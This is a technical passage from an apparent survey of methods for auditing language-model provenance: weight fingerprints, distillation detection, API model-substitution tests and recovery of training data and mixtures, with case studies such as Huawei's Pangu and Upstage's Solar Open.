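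Merging combines the weights of several models, and most methods still detect the parents. Bin Adil and Aamir also recover the proportions. A merged weight is roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights, so they look for the mixture, with shares adding up to one, that best reproduces the merged model. The parents usually descend from one base and are almost identical, so the calculation uses their differences from that base. For one merge with a published configuration, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the true ones. The method works only if the right parents are among the auditor's candidates. Adding a second parent always improves the fit slightly, even when the model is not a merge, so the tool reports a merge only when the improvement is clear.

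Another kind of fingerprint uses biases that a model has before training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random text to untrained models and found that they already favoured particular tokens. One 1.2-billion-parameter model predicted the same token for up to 6% of random inputs, and another that differed only in its random seed predicted a different token for up to 10%. They report that traces of this bias survive training, and that their fingerprint, SeedPrint, can distinguish models trained identically from different seeds. The initial bias was much weaker in a small Llama-style model, where no token was predicted for more than 0.1% of inputs.

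### Why unrelated models can match

In Tang and colleagues' comparison, REEF flagged every unrelated pair of models as related. They trace this to two causes, the first of which is statistical. REEF's similarity measure, CKA, measures whether prompts that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. With 200 prompts and thousands of activation values for each, almost every prompt's activations differ from all the rest in both models, and CKA counts this as agreement. Two sets of random numbers scored 0.976. A standard correction reduced that to 0.001.

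Even with the corrected measure, seven models with no common ancestor scored between 0.61 and 0.80. When Tang and colleagues replaced the models' weights with random numbers and kept the architectures, the average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training had therefore made the models more alike, probably because they learned similar things from similar data. One small Qwen3 base model resembled an unrelated Qwen2.5 model (0.685) slightly more than it resembled its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

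Published error rates for these methods disagree badly. Zhang and colleagues found no false positives for REEF at the same threshold of 0.5. They also report that AttnDiff gives unrelated families scores below 0.22, whereas Tang and colleagues measured an average of 0.75. But the precision Zhang and colleagues report for their own classification test at a threshold of 0.25 implies that 8 of the 33 unrelated models scored at least that high. The two groups used different models and prompts, so an auditor can't reuse a published threshold and has to run many unrelated models through exactly the procedure used in the audit.

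Shared design can also produce a false match in the weights. Transformers are residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply a block's output and input matrices together to get a square matrix M. In trained residual networks of all kinds, M has an unusually large component along the identity matrix, the matrix that leaves its input unchanged. This component shows that a network has been through training but says nothing about its ancestry, and as a lineage test it did worse than guessing. Thakur and Khoury remove it by computing

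R = M − (tr(M)/d) I,

where tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is its width and I is the identity matrix. They then compare what remains. On small GPT-2 models this cut the average similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015. In a test on public models, the method correctly separated three descendants of Llama 2 from seven models with a compatible architecture and a different origin.

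### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Such a model has many alternative feed-forward networks and uses only a few for each token. Four days later a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple method to compare models. Each attention layer has four weight matrices. The researchers computed the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, which gives four curves across the model's layers, and then measured how well the curves of two models correlate. For Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen, the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between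 0.3 and 0.7. As a check, they showed that the curves barely changed in known descendants, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had built from an ordinary one. Critics also found a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the news site TMTPost.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", in a statement quoted by Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab explained the code by saying its developers had followed the usual standards for using open-source code. HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder noted that an archived copy remained. A former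 employee also claimed that Pangu had reused elements of Qwen, according to a news digest in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025). Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could repeat the calculations, and the public exchange ended without a finding either way.

The correlation is suspicious, but its false positive rate is unknown. Each curve has only one point per layer, and twelve models make a small background for comparison. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. A p-value would not help much, because it would test whether the curves are correlated at all, and the curves of unrelated models often are. The copyright line is good evidence of copied code, which Huawei did not deny, but a company can run Alibaba's code on weights that it trained from scratch.

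### Upstage's Solar Open and Zhipu's GLM

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the South Korean company Sionic AI, accused a competitor, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was one of five teams in a government project to develop independent Korean models, and Digital Today reported that one team was due to be eliminated that month.

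Ko had compared the models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale activations between layers, and found a cosine similarity of 96.8%, according to KoreaTechDesk. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, held a public verification meeting in Seoul and said the company had trained the model from scratch. Asia Business Daily reports that Kim called the similarity a statistical illusion and pointed out that these weights make up about 0.0004% of the model. As in the Pangu case, there was a side issue about code. Upstage said the licence allowed its use of parts of an open-source codebase, and it corrected the attribution.

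Kim's point about size is weak on its own, since 0.0004% of 100 billion is still some 400,000 numbers, enough for a fingerprint. The objection to the cosine is much stronger. LayerNorm weights normally start at 1 in every model and tend to remain positive. Suppose that two unrelated models have weights that average 1 and vary around it independently with a standard deviation of 0.18. Their cosine similarity will be about

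1 / (1 + 0.18²) ≈ 0.97,

which is practically Ko's figure. If the auditor subtracts the average first, the similarity drops to about zero.

Sionic AI came to accept this. Its revised analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, explains that the shared average can inflate the cosine, and that even 0.99 means little without a baseline from other pairs of models. The dispute was over within days. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the science minister thanked both chief executives, and Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* describes industry calls for a proper verification system. The accusation failed because its evidence did not support it. This does not show that the models are independent, and a comparison of LayerNorm weights could not have shown that.

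Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool with the Pangu dispute in mind. It prints the scores of unrelated pairs next to every result, and reports a match only as "statistically consistent with derivation". It treats estimated probabilities between 0.5 and 0.9 as inconclusive. On 15 public models with well-documented origins, the tool identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and reported no false matches in 107 comparisons with the wrong candidate.

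### From pairs to family trees

Similarity is symmetric, so neither Zhu and colleagues' tests nor Thakur and Khoury's score can tell a parent from a child, or either from a sibling. Horwitz and colleagues try to recover the direction as well. In a family of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with the number of steps between them in the tree, so the closest models are probably parent and child. To decide which is which, they compute the kurtosis of each layer's weights w,

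E[(w − μ)⁴] / ( E[(w − μ)²] )²,

where μ is the average weight and E means the average over the layer. It is higher when a layer has more extreme values. They found that it rises almost steadily during pretraining and falls during fine-tuning. An algorithm then looks for the tree that best fits both the distances and the directions.

To use the method, an auditor has to specify which kind of training separates the models. If one model was fine-tuned from the other, the one with the higher kurtosis is the parent, but if one was made by continuing the other's pretraining, the one with the higher kurtosis is the child. Horwitz and colleagues think that people generally know whether a model is a foundation model or a specialised one. Still, an auditor who mistakes a long continuation of pretraining for fine-tuning would get the family tree backwards. A tree also gives each model a single parent,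 so it cannot represent a model made by merging several others.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, address false claims of parentage, such as presenting a model's grandparent as its parent. They build a third model by adding the difference between the parent's and the child's weights to the parent's starting weights. This model should contain whatever knowledge the child lost or changed. If the claim is true, the child's knowledge and the third model's should add up to the parent's. Most outside auditors could not use this method because it requires the parent's starting weights, which the parent's developer would normally have to supply.

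### What a match establishes

A positive result from a well-calibrated test shows that two models share ancestry, meaning that at least some of their weights come from the same training run. This is often what an auditor needs to find a reference model, but it may not be precise enough. In an example from Bin Adil and Aamir, a fine-tune matches two closely related versions of Mistral-7B equally well, so their tool reports a tie. Even if the test identifies the right ancestor, the training stage under study may have started from a different checkpoint.

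Auditors can also learn very little from shared ancestry about what happened after the models diverged. The same match would appear whether the developer later trained the model on medical textbooks or on flattery, and regardless of what behaviour it rewarded. A match also doesn't show what the developer intended or whether it broke any rules, since many licences allow others to build on a model.

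A negative result is harder to interpret. The two models may have separate origins, or further training and pruning may have removed the fingerprint. A developer can also sometimes disguise a model's origin deliberately. Distillation leaves no inherited weights to find, so a student that started from its own random weights and learned everything from another company's model would correctly pass as independent.

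## Can outputs alone show where a model came from?

Comparing weights can miss that one model was distilled from another, but the distilled model's outputs may still resemble its teacher's. An auditor with only API access can use outputs to investigate whether a model descends from a known one, whether it was trained on another model's text, and whether the API runs the model its provider advertises.

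### Testing for descent

Fine-tuning usually leaves many of a model's small habits intact, including which word it picks when several would do. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use this to test for descent. They send short random prompts to two models, take each model's most likely next token, and compute the share of prompts on which the models agree,

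μ = (1/T) Σⱼ 1[ f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ) ],

where f is the suspected parent, g is the model under test, T is the number of prompts, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost every model would continue in the same way.

No fixed value of μ is enough to show that g descends from f, because agreement depends on how heavily the developer fine-tuned g. So the researchers also measure how often g agrees with control models, which are comparable models that are clearly not its ancestors. For each control, they use a z-test to check whether g agrees with f more often than with the control, by more than chance would explain. They count f as the parent only if it passes the test against every control.

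An auditor usually has more than one candidate parent to test. Suppose there are 200 candidates, none of them the real parent, and each test has a false positive rate of 1%. On average, 200 × 0.01 = 2 candidates will match by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so a candidate would need a p-value below 0.01/200 = 0.00005. Nikolić and colleagues use a slightly less strict version called Holm–Bonferroni, which compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, where α is the overall error rate and m is the number of tests. They also start by finding the model most similar to g among all candidates and controls, rather than testing each candidate separately. If that model is a control, they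 stop. Otherwise, they test whether it is significantly more similar to g than each of the others.

They tested the method on two collections from Hugging Face with more than 600 models, ranging from 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents it reported were correct (the precision), and it found 80–90% of the true parent–child pairs (the recall). When they chose prompts on which the candidates disagree, 500 prompts gave similar results.

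In the collection of smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. Precision fell because the test checks whether f is more similar to g than the controls are, which can be true even if f is not g's parent. Two unrelated models can agree unusually often because they learned from similar data, and with enough prompts the test detects this similarity. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not help, since the similarity is real.

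The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, precision was 55% in a collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in a more varied one that included medical and coding models. Two medical models, for instance, will look related if all the controls are general-purpose. An auditor must already have a fair idea of what kind of training the target had to choose good controls. The experiments also assume that the developer did not alter the outputs to hide the model's origin.

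### Detecting distillation

An obvious way to look for a teacher is to measure how well the student predicts each candidate's text. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that this works badly, because some models' text is easier for any model to predict. They compare the student S with a reference model R instead, ideally the checkpoint from just before distillation. Each candidate teacher T answers a set of prompts and receives the score

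score(T) = average of [ ℓ_R(y_T) − ℓ_S(y_T) ],

where y_T is the candidate's answer and ℓ is a model's average loss per token on it. A high score means that T's text became easier to predict somewhere between R and S.

In a controlled test, researchers fine-tuned four small models, each time on about 1,000 mathematical answers from one of three teachers, and kept the 19 students whose mathematics improved. With the right reference, the method picked the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19. Without a reference, the raw loss did not identify the correct teacher for any student of two of the three teachers. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models, although the researchers did not know exactly how those models had been trained. In one small student, the signal appeared after 32 training examples.

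The method needs the probabilities that the student assigns to text the auditor chooses, which an API that returns only text does not provide. It also needs the teacher's reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, accuracy on the seven public models fell to zero. This is a serious problem when a teacher's reasoning is hidden or summarised. Unusual instructions to the teacher can also interfere with identification. When one teacher had written its answers under a special prompt template, the method identified it for only two of four students. This rose to three when the auditor first showed each candidate some examples of the student's writing.

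Picking the best candidate also assumes that the real teacher is on the list. To decide whether any candidate taught the student, Rawat and colleagues require the top score to exceed the second by a minimum margin, which they set using students with known teachers. When those students included others taught by the same teacher, the test detected the teacher in 13 of 19 cases and never identified a wrong model once the real teacher was off the list. It wrongly identified another model in 5 of 19 cases when the margin was set without that teacher's students.

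### The wrong reference model

The result can depend on the choice of reference model. In one of Rawat and colleagues' tests, the students were trained from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned model. The method always identified GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as their teacher when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was the reference, but never when the reference was the version from before instruction tuning. The comparison with the earlier version also included the effects of Meta's own instruction tuning, which probably obscured the effect of the distillation.

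Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, studied a mistake that an auditor could make even more easily. DeepSeek had trained two small Qwen2.5-Math models on R1's answers, and other groups had trained these further and released the resulting models. The researchers audited 12 of these models. Ten had gone through reward-based or self-play training with no new text from R1, while the other two were trained on more R1 text.

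They applied Rawat and colleagues' method twice, once with the Qwen model from before distillation as the reference and once with the descendant's immediate parent, which had already learned from R1. They also tried their own method, SCOUT, which uses no reference model. The table shows how many of the 12 descendants each approach attributed to R1 when choosing from ten candidates. Random guessing would get 1.2 right on average.

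| Prompts | Reference from before distillation | Already distilled parent as reference | SCOUT, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| s1 (mathematics) | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| OASST1 (conversation) | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Dolly (conversation) | 4 | 2 | 12 |

On both sets of mathematics prompts, changing the reference reduced a perfect result to 3 out of 12. To see why, write ℓ₀ for the loss on some text before distillation, ℓ₁ for the distilled parent's loss and ℓ₂ for the descendant's. Then

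ℓ₀ − ℓ₂ = (ℓ₀ − ℓ₁) + (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

The first bracket contains the effect of learning from R1, and the second contains the effect of everything that came later. With the parent as the reference, the auditor measures only the second. Some invented losses show how this can change the answer:

| Author of the text | Before distillation | Distilled parent | Descendant | Score with the first reference | Score with the parent as reference |
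|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Another candidate | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

R1 ranks first by a wide margin with the first reference but not with the second. Both scores are correct, but they measure different stretches of training. With the second reference, the parent and the descendant both predict R1's text well, so R1's influence cancels out. The method then ranks the candidates by small side effects of the later training, yet it still returns a top candidate. The same problem arises when separating RL from an earlier SFT stage without the checkpoint between them.

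An auditor could easily choose the parent as the reference, because it is the descendant's closest relative and a provenance test, on weights or on outputs, would tend to point to it. The parent is the right reference for studying only the last stage of training. But the auditor would have to know that the parent was a distilled model to know to go back one step further, and the audit was supposed to find that out. If several ancestors are available, the auditor can repeat the test with each one as the reference and see between which two checkpoints a teacher's text became easier to predict.

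The conversation prompts gave poor results even with the right reference. The later training cannot be the main cause, because the method also missed both distilled parents on OASST1 and one of them on Dolly, and neither parent had gone through later training. Rawat and colleagues had found that coding prompts could still identify students trained on mathematics, so a method can work across one change of subject but not another.

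### Finding a teacher from text alone

SCOUT works with text only, so the API auditor could use it. It replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five. This captures habits such as Qwen-3-8B's frequent "let me" or the numbered step headings of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Averaging over many answers gives a profile of each candidate, from which Jang and colleagues drop the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates. They then compute

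Z(S, T) = [ d(S, T) − m(T) ] / σ(T).

Here d(S, T) is the average distance between the student's answers and candidate T's profile, m(T) is the average distance of the other candidates' answers from that profile, and σ(T) is the spread of those distances. The candidate with the lowest Z is the most likely teacher. The adjustment matters because some candidates have an ordinary style, fairly close to everyone's.

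SCOUT chose R1 as the source for every descendant in all four tests and for neither of the two Qwen models from before distillation. This was easy on mathematics prompts, where two language models asked which candidate's style matched best were right for at least 11 of the 12 descendants. On conversation prompts, they were right for at most one. SCOUT's success on conversation is therefore more impressive, but it depended on what share of the patterns the researchers dropped. On OASST1, it found all 12 descendants when they dropped 10% or 15%, but only one when they dropped none or 25%. They call 10–15% a stable range because it also worked in their other tests, but an auditor with an unfamiliar target would have no known answers to check the setting against.

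Further distillation can replace the evidence of a model's original teacher with evidence of a new one. Jang and colleagues took students of one teacher and trained them on 800 answers from another. After a quarter of this training, SCOUT identified the second teacher in all 36 cases. In a separate experiment with 1,000 answers, the researchers removed the second teacher from the list of candidates after training. SCOUT then identified the first teacher in 6 of 18 cases, the rate expected from guessing among the remaining three. A developer could therefore hide a teacher with fairly little extra training, although switching to a weaker teacher lowered the students' median scores on two mathematics benchmarks by 10.5 and 13.6 percentage points.

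There is also a limit that no test of outputs can beat. Suppose an auditor has to decide between two equally likely training histories. The share of correct decisions is at most

(1 + TV) / 2,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two histories give to any set of outputs. If TV is 0.2, even the best test is right at most 60% of the time, and if the histories lead to identical outputs it can only guess. A failure to find a teacher therefore does not show that the model never had one.

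### When models have learned from each other

Resemblance points to one teacher only if the candidates differ enough from each other. Jang and colleagues tested this with seven models that had learned from R1. With the original ten candidates, SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all seven. When they added the other six R1-trained models as candidates, it identified R1 for only one. The other text-only methods did no better. Rawat and colleagues' method, with the right reference, still identified R1 for six. Knowing what the student was like before distillation helped distinguish between candidates when the student's current text was not enough.

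For many commercial models, nobody outside the company has a suitable earlier checkpoint, and the candidates have probably learned from one another. Rawat and colleagues examined three prominent cases:

| Model under test | Reference | Candidates ranked at or near the top |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | o1 (OpenAI), QwQ-32B-Preview |
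| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | GPT-2 XL | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview |

The first case is the strongest, because the reference is a close predecessor and DeepSeek released R1 between the two QwQ models. Together, the first two results are consistent with text having passed from QwQ-32B-Preview to R1 and then to QwQ-32B. The third result is almost impossible to interpret, because its reference, GPT-2 XL, is a much older and very different model, so the score covers almost everything OpenAI changed in the meantime. R1 could also rank high because R1 and GPT-OSS both picked up patterns from o1. The score for o1 itself is too low because OpenAI does not release its full reasoning.

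A second test checks for the frequent use of unusual characters, which is specific to o1. The researchers replaced these characters in o1's text with plain codes and measured how much the loss rose, relative to the reference. It rose by 0.057 to 0.073 for students that had certainly learned from o1, and by at most 0.037 for models that probably had not. For R1 it rose by 0.937. This is more than ten times the rise in the known cases, so it is hard to interpret as simply stronger evidence that R1 learned from o1, and the distant reference may account for much of it. Rawat and colleagues present all three cases as preliminary.

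It is also unclear which teacher these methods would find if one model wrote the training text and another rephrased it. In such cases, an auditor may be able to tell that a model learned from either R1 or another model trained on R1, but not which.

### Checking which model an API serves

All these tests assume that the replies come from the model under audit. This assumption can be wrong for innocent reasons, as when Anthropic's classifiers diverted requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model. It can also be wrong because a provider substitutes a cheaper model to save money.

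Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and compares the two sets of answers with

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where y and y′ are answers from the trusted copy, z and z′ are answers from the API, E is an average, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both sources run the same model with the same settings, answers are as similar between the sources as within them, and the expected result is zero. To find out how large a value could arise by chance, the auditor can mix the two sets at random many times and recompute it.

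With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included quantisation and watermarking, which marks text as machine-written. The test detected swaps to a different model more easily. It could also use a model's continuations of Wikipedia articles to detect light fine-tuning on computer code, so outputs can reveal that a model has changed without showing what the new training was. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for four Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

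Later work found the test less reliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, often close to its 5% false positive rate. It could also flag reputable providers because of differences in the software they used to run a model. Dishonest providers could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes this risk into account.

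The underlying difficulty is that an honest provider can run the same weights in many ways. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score each reply under the claimed model, whose weights the auditor needs, by

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²),

where sₜ is how surprising the model finds token t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise it would expect there. Most honest settings shift all the scores together, so the researchers first adjust the temperature, the setting for how random the sampling is, until the scores centre on zero. They then count the replies that still score above 3, and compare the count with what 16 to 19 honest configurations produce.

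The researchers simulated a provider that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, while its false alarm rate stayed below 7% on each of 26 ordinary endpoints. Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test, which the researchers recalibrated to tolerate the same honest configurations, never caught the substitution on the short replies where the tests could be compared. But when the substitute was the claimed model's predecessor, served from its developer's own platform, the new test caught at most 7% of cases on long replies, even with a quarter of the requests diverted.

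System prompts, the instructions a provider adds before the user's message, triggered the test more often than quantisation did. One endpoint openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, though it may well have been serving the right weights. Endpoints with weights quantised to four bits almost always passed when replies were short. When replies were long, the test never flagged the quantised endpoints serving a Qwen model, but it flagged those serving a Gemma model without an added system prompt in 2% to 36% of audits. A flag therefore does not prove that the provider substituted another model, and a pass does not show that it runs the model at full precision.

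For closed models, the auditor has no weights to compare. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's API with the developer's official one, using the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of an endpoint with itself. But because it uses the official API as the reference, it cannot show whether that API serves the model the developer describes.

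## How much of the training recipe can be recovered?

Tests for descent and distillation can show which other models contributed to the one under audit. The recipe also includes the optimiser and its settings, the training text and the proportions in which the developer mixed it, the architecture, and the post-training methods. Researchers have tried to recover each of these, usually from models far smaller than commercial ones and with part of the recipe already known.

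### Optimisers and other settings

One approach is to train thousands of networks with known settings, then train a classifier to predict those settings from the weights. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) did this in *Classifying the classifier* with 16,000 small image-recognition networks of 20,000 to 390,000 weights each. On networks with the same architecture, their best classifier was fairly accurate at predicting the training dataset, the optimiser, the activation function, the method of setting the starting weights, and the use of augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). It did poorly on batch size, the number of examples per update. A much simpler classifier, given only statistics such as the mean and percentiles of each layer's weights, was nearly as accurate on several settings.

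Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, tried to recover training settings from four collections of networks with 4,970 parameters each. A classifier given the raw weights correctly identified the optimiser for 73% to 80% of networks and the initialisation method for 91% to 96%. The learning rate was harder to recover, and even their best method explained less than half of its variation.

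The figure for initialisation is probably too optimistic for an audit. All the networks in these collections used the same random seed, so those with the same initialisation method tended to end up close together. An auditor would not normally know the seed. In another collection of about 2,900 tiny networks with varying seeds, the best approach identified which of six initialisation methods had been used only 47% of the time.

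A classifier can also check a claim that a model was trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the model by clipping each example's gradient and adding random noise. Jiménez López, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Infer the Presence of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning*, trained 160,000 small networks, half of them with differential privacy. Their classifiers were more than 99% accurate on networks with the same architecture and training dataset as the ones they were trained on. Classifiers trained on fully connected networks were only 71% to 85% accurate on convolutional ones, where guessing would give 50%.

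The starting weights matter even more. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) trained a simple classifier to predict which 25 of 50 image classes each network had learned. The classifier was 84% accurate when all the networks started from the same briefly pretrained model, but only 50% accurate, no better than guessing, when each started from its own random weights. Adding networks that started from other models to the classifier's training data made it less accurate. A more elaborate method was 71% to 89% accurate on larger image models, including ResNet-101, but it needs a separate classifier for each starting model. An auditor therefore has to establish which model a network started from before using this method.

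All these experiments used image models, and it is unclear how well the approach would work on large language models. Training thousands of them from scratch for calibration is not feasible, though one could fine-tune many copies of a small base model.

An auditor with the starting checkpoint can recover a few settings of a language model without any classifier. Subtracting the old weights from the new shows which layers the developer froze, because the difference there is zero. It can also reveal LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that learns an update

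ΔW = BA,

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. The rank of ΔW, the number of independent directions in which it changes the matrix, is then at most r. With r = 16 and a matrix thousands of columns wide, that is easy to distinguish from ordinary fine-tuning, which usually changes far more directions. Rounding the weights blurs the difference, and a later round of ordinary fine-tuning would hide it.

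### The training text

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, look for public text that could have produced a given fine-tuned model. They assume that the auditor has both the starting checkpoint θ₀ and the final weights θ_f, and knows the optimiser and the number of training steps. Their method, SELECT, rests on the idea that training on the right text should push the weights from θ₀ towards θ_f. A single text x gets the score

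−∇ℓ(x; θ₀) · (θ_f − θ₀),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on x. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a large set of public texts. If the target is a classifier, have the final model label them.
2. Create stand-ins for the missing intermediate checkpoints by taking points on the straight line between θ₀ and θ_f.
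3. Compute each text's gradient at these points. To save memory, use only the last layer and compress the result to 4,096 numbers.
4. Build up a selection one text at a time, so that the combined push of all the chosen texts points towards θ_f.

The last step is to assess the texts together, because the highest-scoring ones tend to be near-duplicates. On all three classification tasks, taking the top-scoring texts did worse than choosing texts at random.

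Morris and colleagues usually chose 1,000 texts from 10,000 and trained a new model on them. The first three rows of the table give that model's accuracy. The last two give its perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens its prediction is spread across at each step, so lower is better.

| Target model and task | Random texts | Texts chosen by SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, news topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
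| GPT-2 medium, encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| GPT-2 medium, film reviews (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

SELECT found useful substitutes for the training data rather than the data itself. In the SFT test with the 3-billion-parameter model, the chosen texts were on average hardly closer in meaning to the real ones than random texts were (a distance of 1.329 against 1.331). In a separate check of this measure, a selection made up entirely of real training examples scored 0.685. Different texts can move the weights in much the same direction, just as different rewards can produce the same behaviour. The method got closer to the real data when the researchers included some of it among the candidates.

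The choice of candidate texts had a large effect. For the news classifier, retraining on texts selected from Wikipedia gave 79.2% accuracy, while retraining on texts selected from film reviews gave 36.3%, compared with 25% from guessing. The optimiser mattered less. Morris and colleagues tried all nine pairings of three optimisers for training the target and retraining on the chosen texts, and SELECT beat random selection every time. These tests used the true starting checkpoint, which is harder for an auditor to obtain. With the wrong checkpoint, θ_f − θ₀ would include the effects of unrelated training, and SELECT would choose texts to match those too.

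### The data mixture

Auditors often care less about individual texts than about proportions, such as how much of the data was medical. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates these proportions from the same two sets of weights. The auditor must also know which domains the data covered and be able to sample labelled examples from the source the developer used.

WARP creates 15 points between the base model and the fine-tuned one. At each point θₜ, it gives every sample text i the score

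mᵢ,ₜ = −gᵢ(θₜ) · (θ_f − θₜ) / ‖θ_f − θₜ‖,

where gᵢ is the text's gradient. A high score means that training on this text would move the model in the direction it actually went. Averaging the scores by domain gives a table with one row per domain and one column per point. A fixed formula can turn this table into proportions, or the auditor can train a small network to do it, using copies of the base model fine-tuned on known mixtures.

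Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2 Small, with 40 known mixtures for each of four datasets. With the trained network, WARP's estimates of each domain's share were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points on BERT and 10.4 on GPT-2. A simpler method, which counts the sample texts that membership inference flags in each domain, was off by 6.3 and 14.1 points. Assuming equal shares gave an error of 15.4 points.

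The average for GPT-2 hides large differences between datasets:

| GPT-2 Small, average error per domain | Assuming equal shares | Membership inference | WARP with trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (3 domains) | 0.220 | 0.214 | 0.106 |
| AG News (4 domains) | 0.179 | 0.200 | 0.115 |
| Yelp (5 domains) | 0.149 | 0.091 | 0.129 |
| Yahoo (10 domains) | 0.069 | 0.059 | 0.064 |

WARP was clearly best on the first two datasets, but membership inference beat it on the other two. The "domains" were only the classes of each dataset, such as news topics or star ratings. A commercial developer mixes web pages, code, books and synthetic text, and an auditor may not have the full list of domains. WARP's estimated shares always add up to one, so if the auditor leaves code off the list, its share goes to the other domains and the auditor can't detect the mistake from the result.

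Another test used GPT-2 models at three points in fine-tuning: after 9 passes through the data, after 12 (when the model had converged) and after 18 (well past convergence). The errors with the trained network were 0.130, 0.147 and 0.124, so the auditor didn't need to know when the developer had stopped. With the fixed formula they were 0.175, 0.183 and 0.193, the last two worse than assuming equal shares (0.179). All three points came from a single fine-tuning run. Huang and colleagues leave to future work models that went through several kinds of training, such as SFT followed by preference optimisation.

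### Tokenisers and memorised text

The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, gives auditors a clue to the data mixture even without the model's weights. Most developers build it with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The order of the merges records which pairs were most common in the tokeniser's training text. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) uses this order to estimate the proportions of languages and code in that text.

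Suppose, with invented numbers, that "th" occurs 3 times per 100 characters in English and never in French, while "es" occurs once in English and twice in French. If the tokeniser merged "th" first, the English share α must satisfy

3α ≥ α + 2(1 − α),

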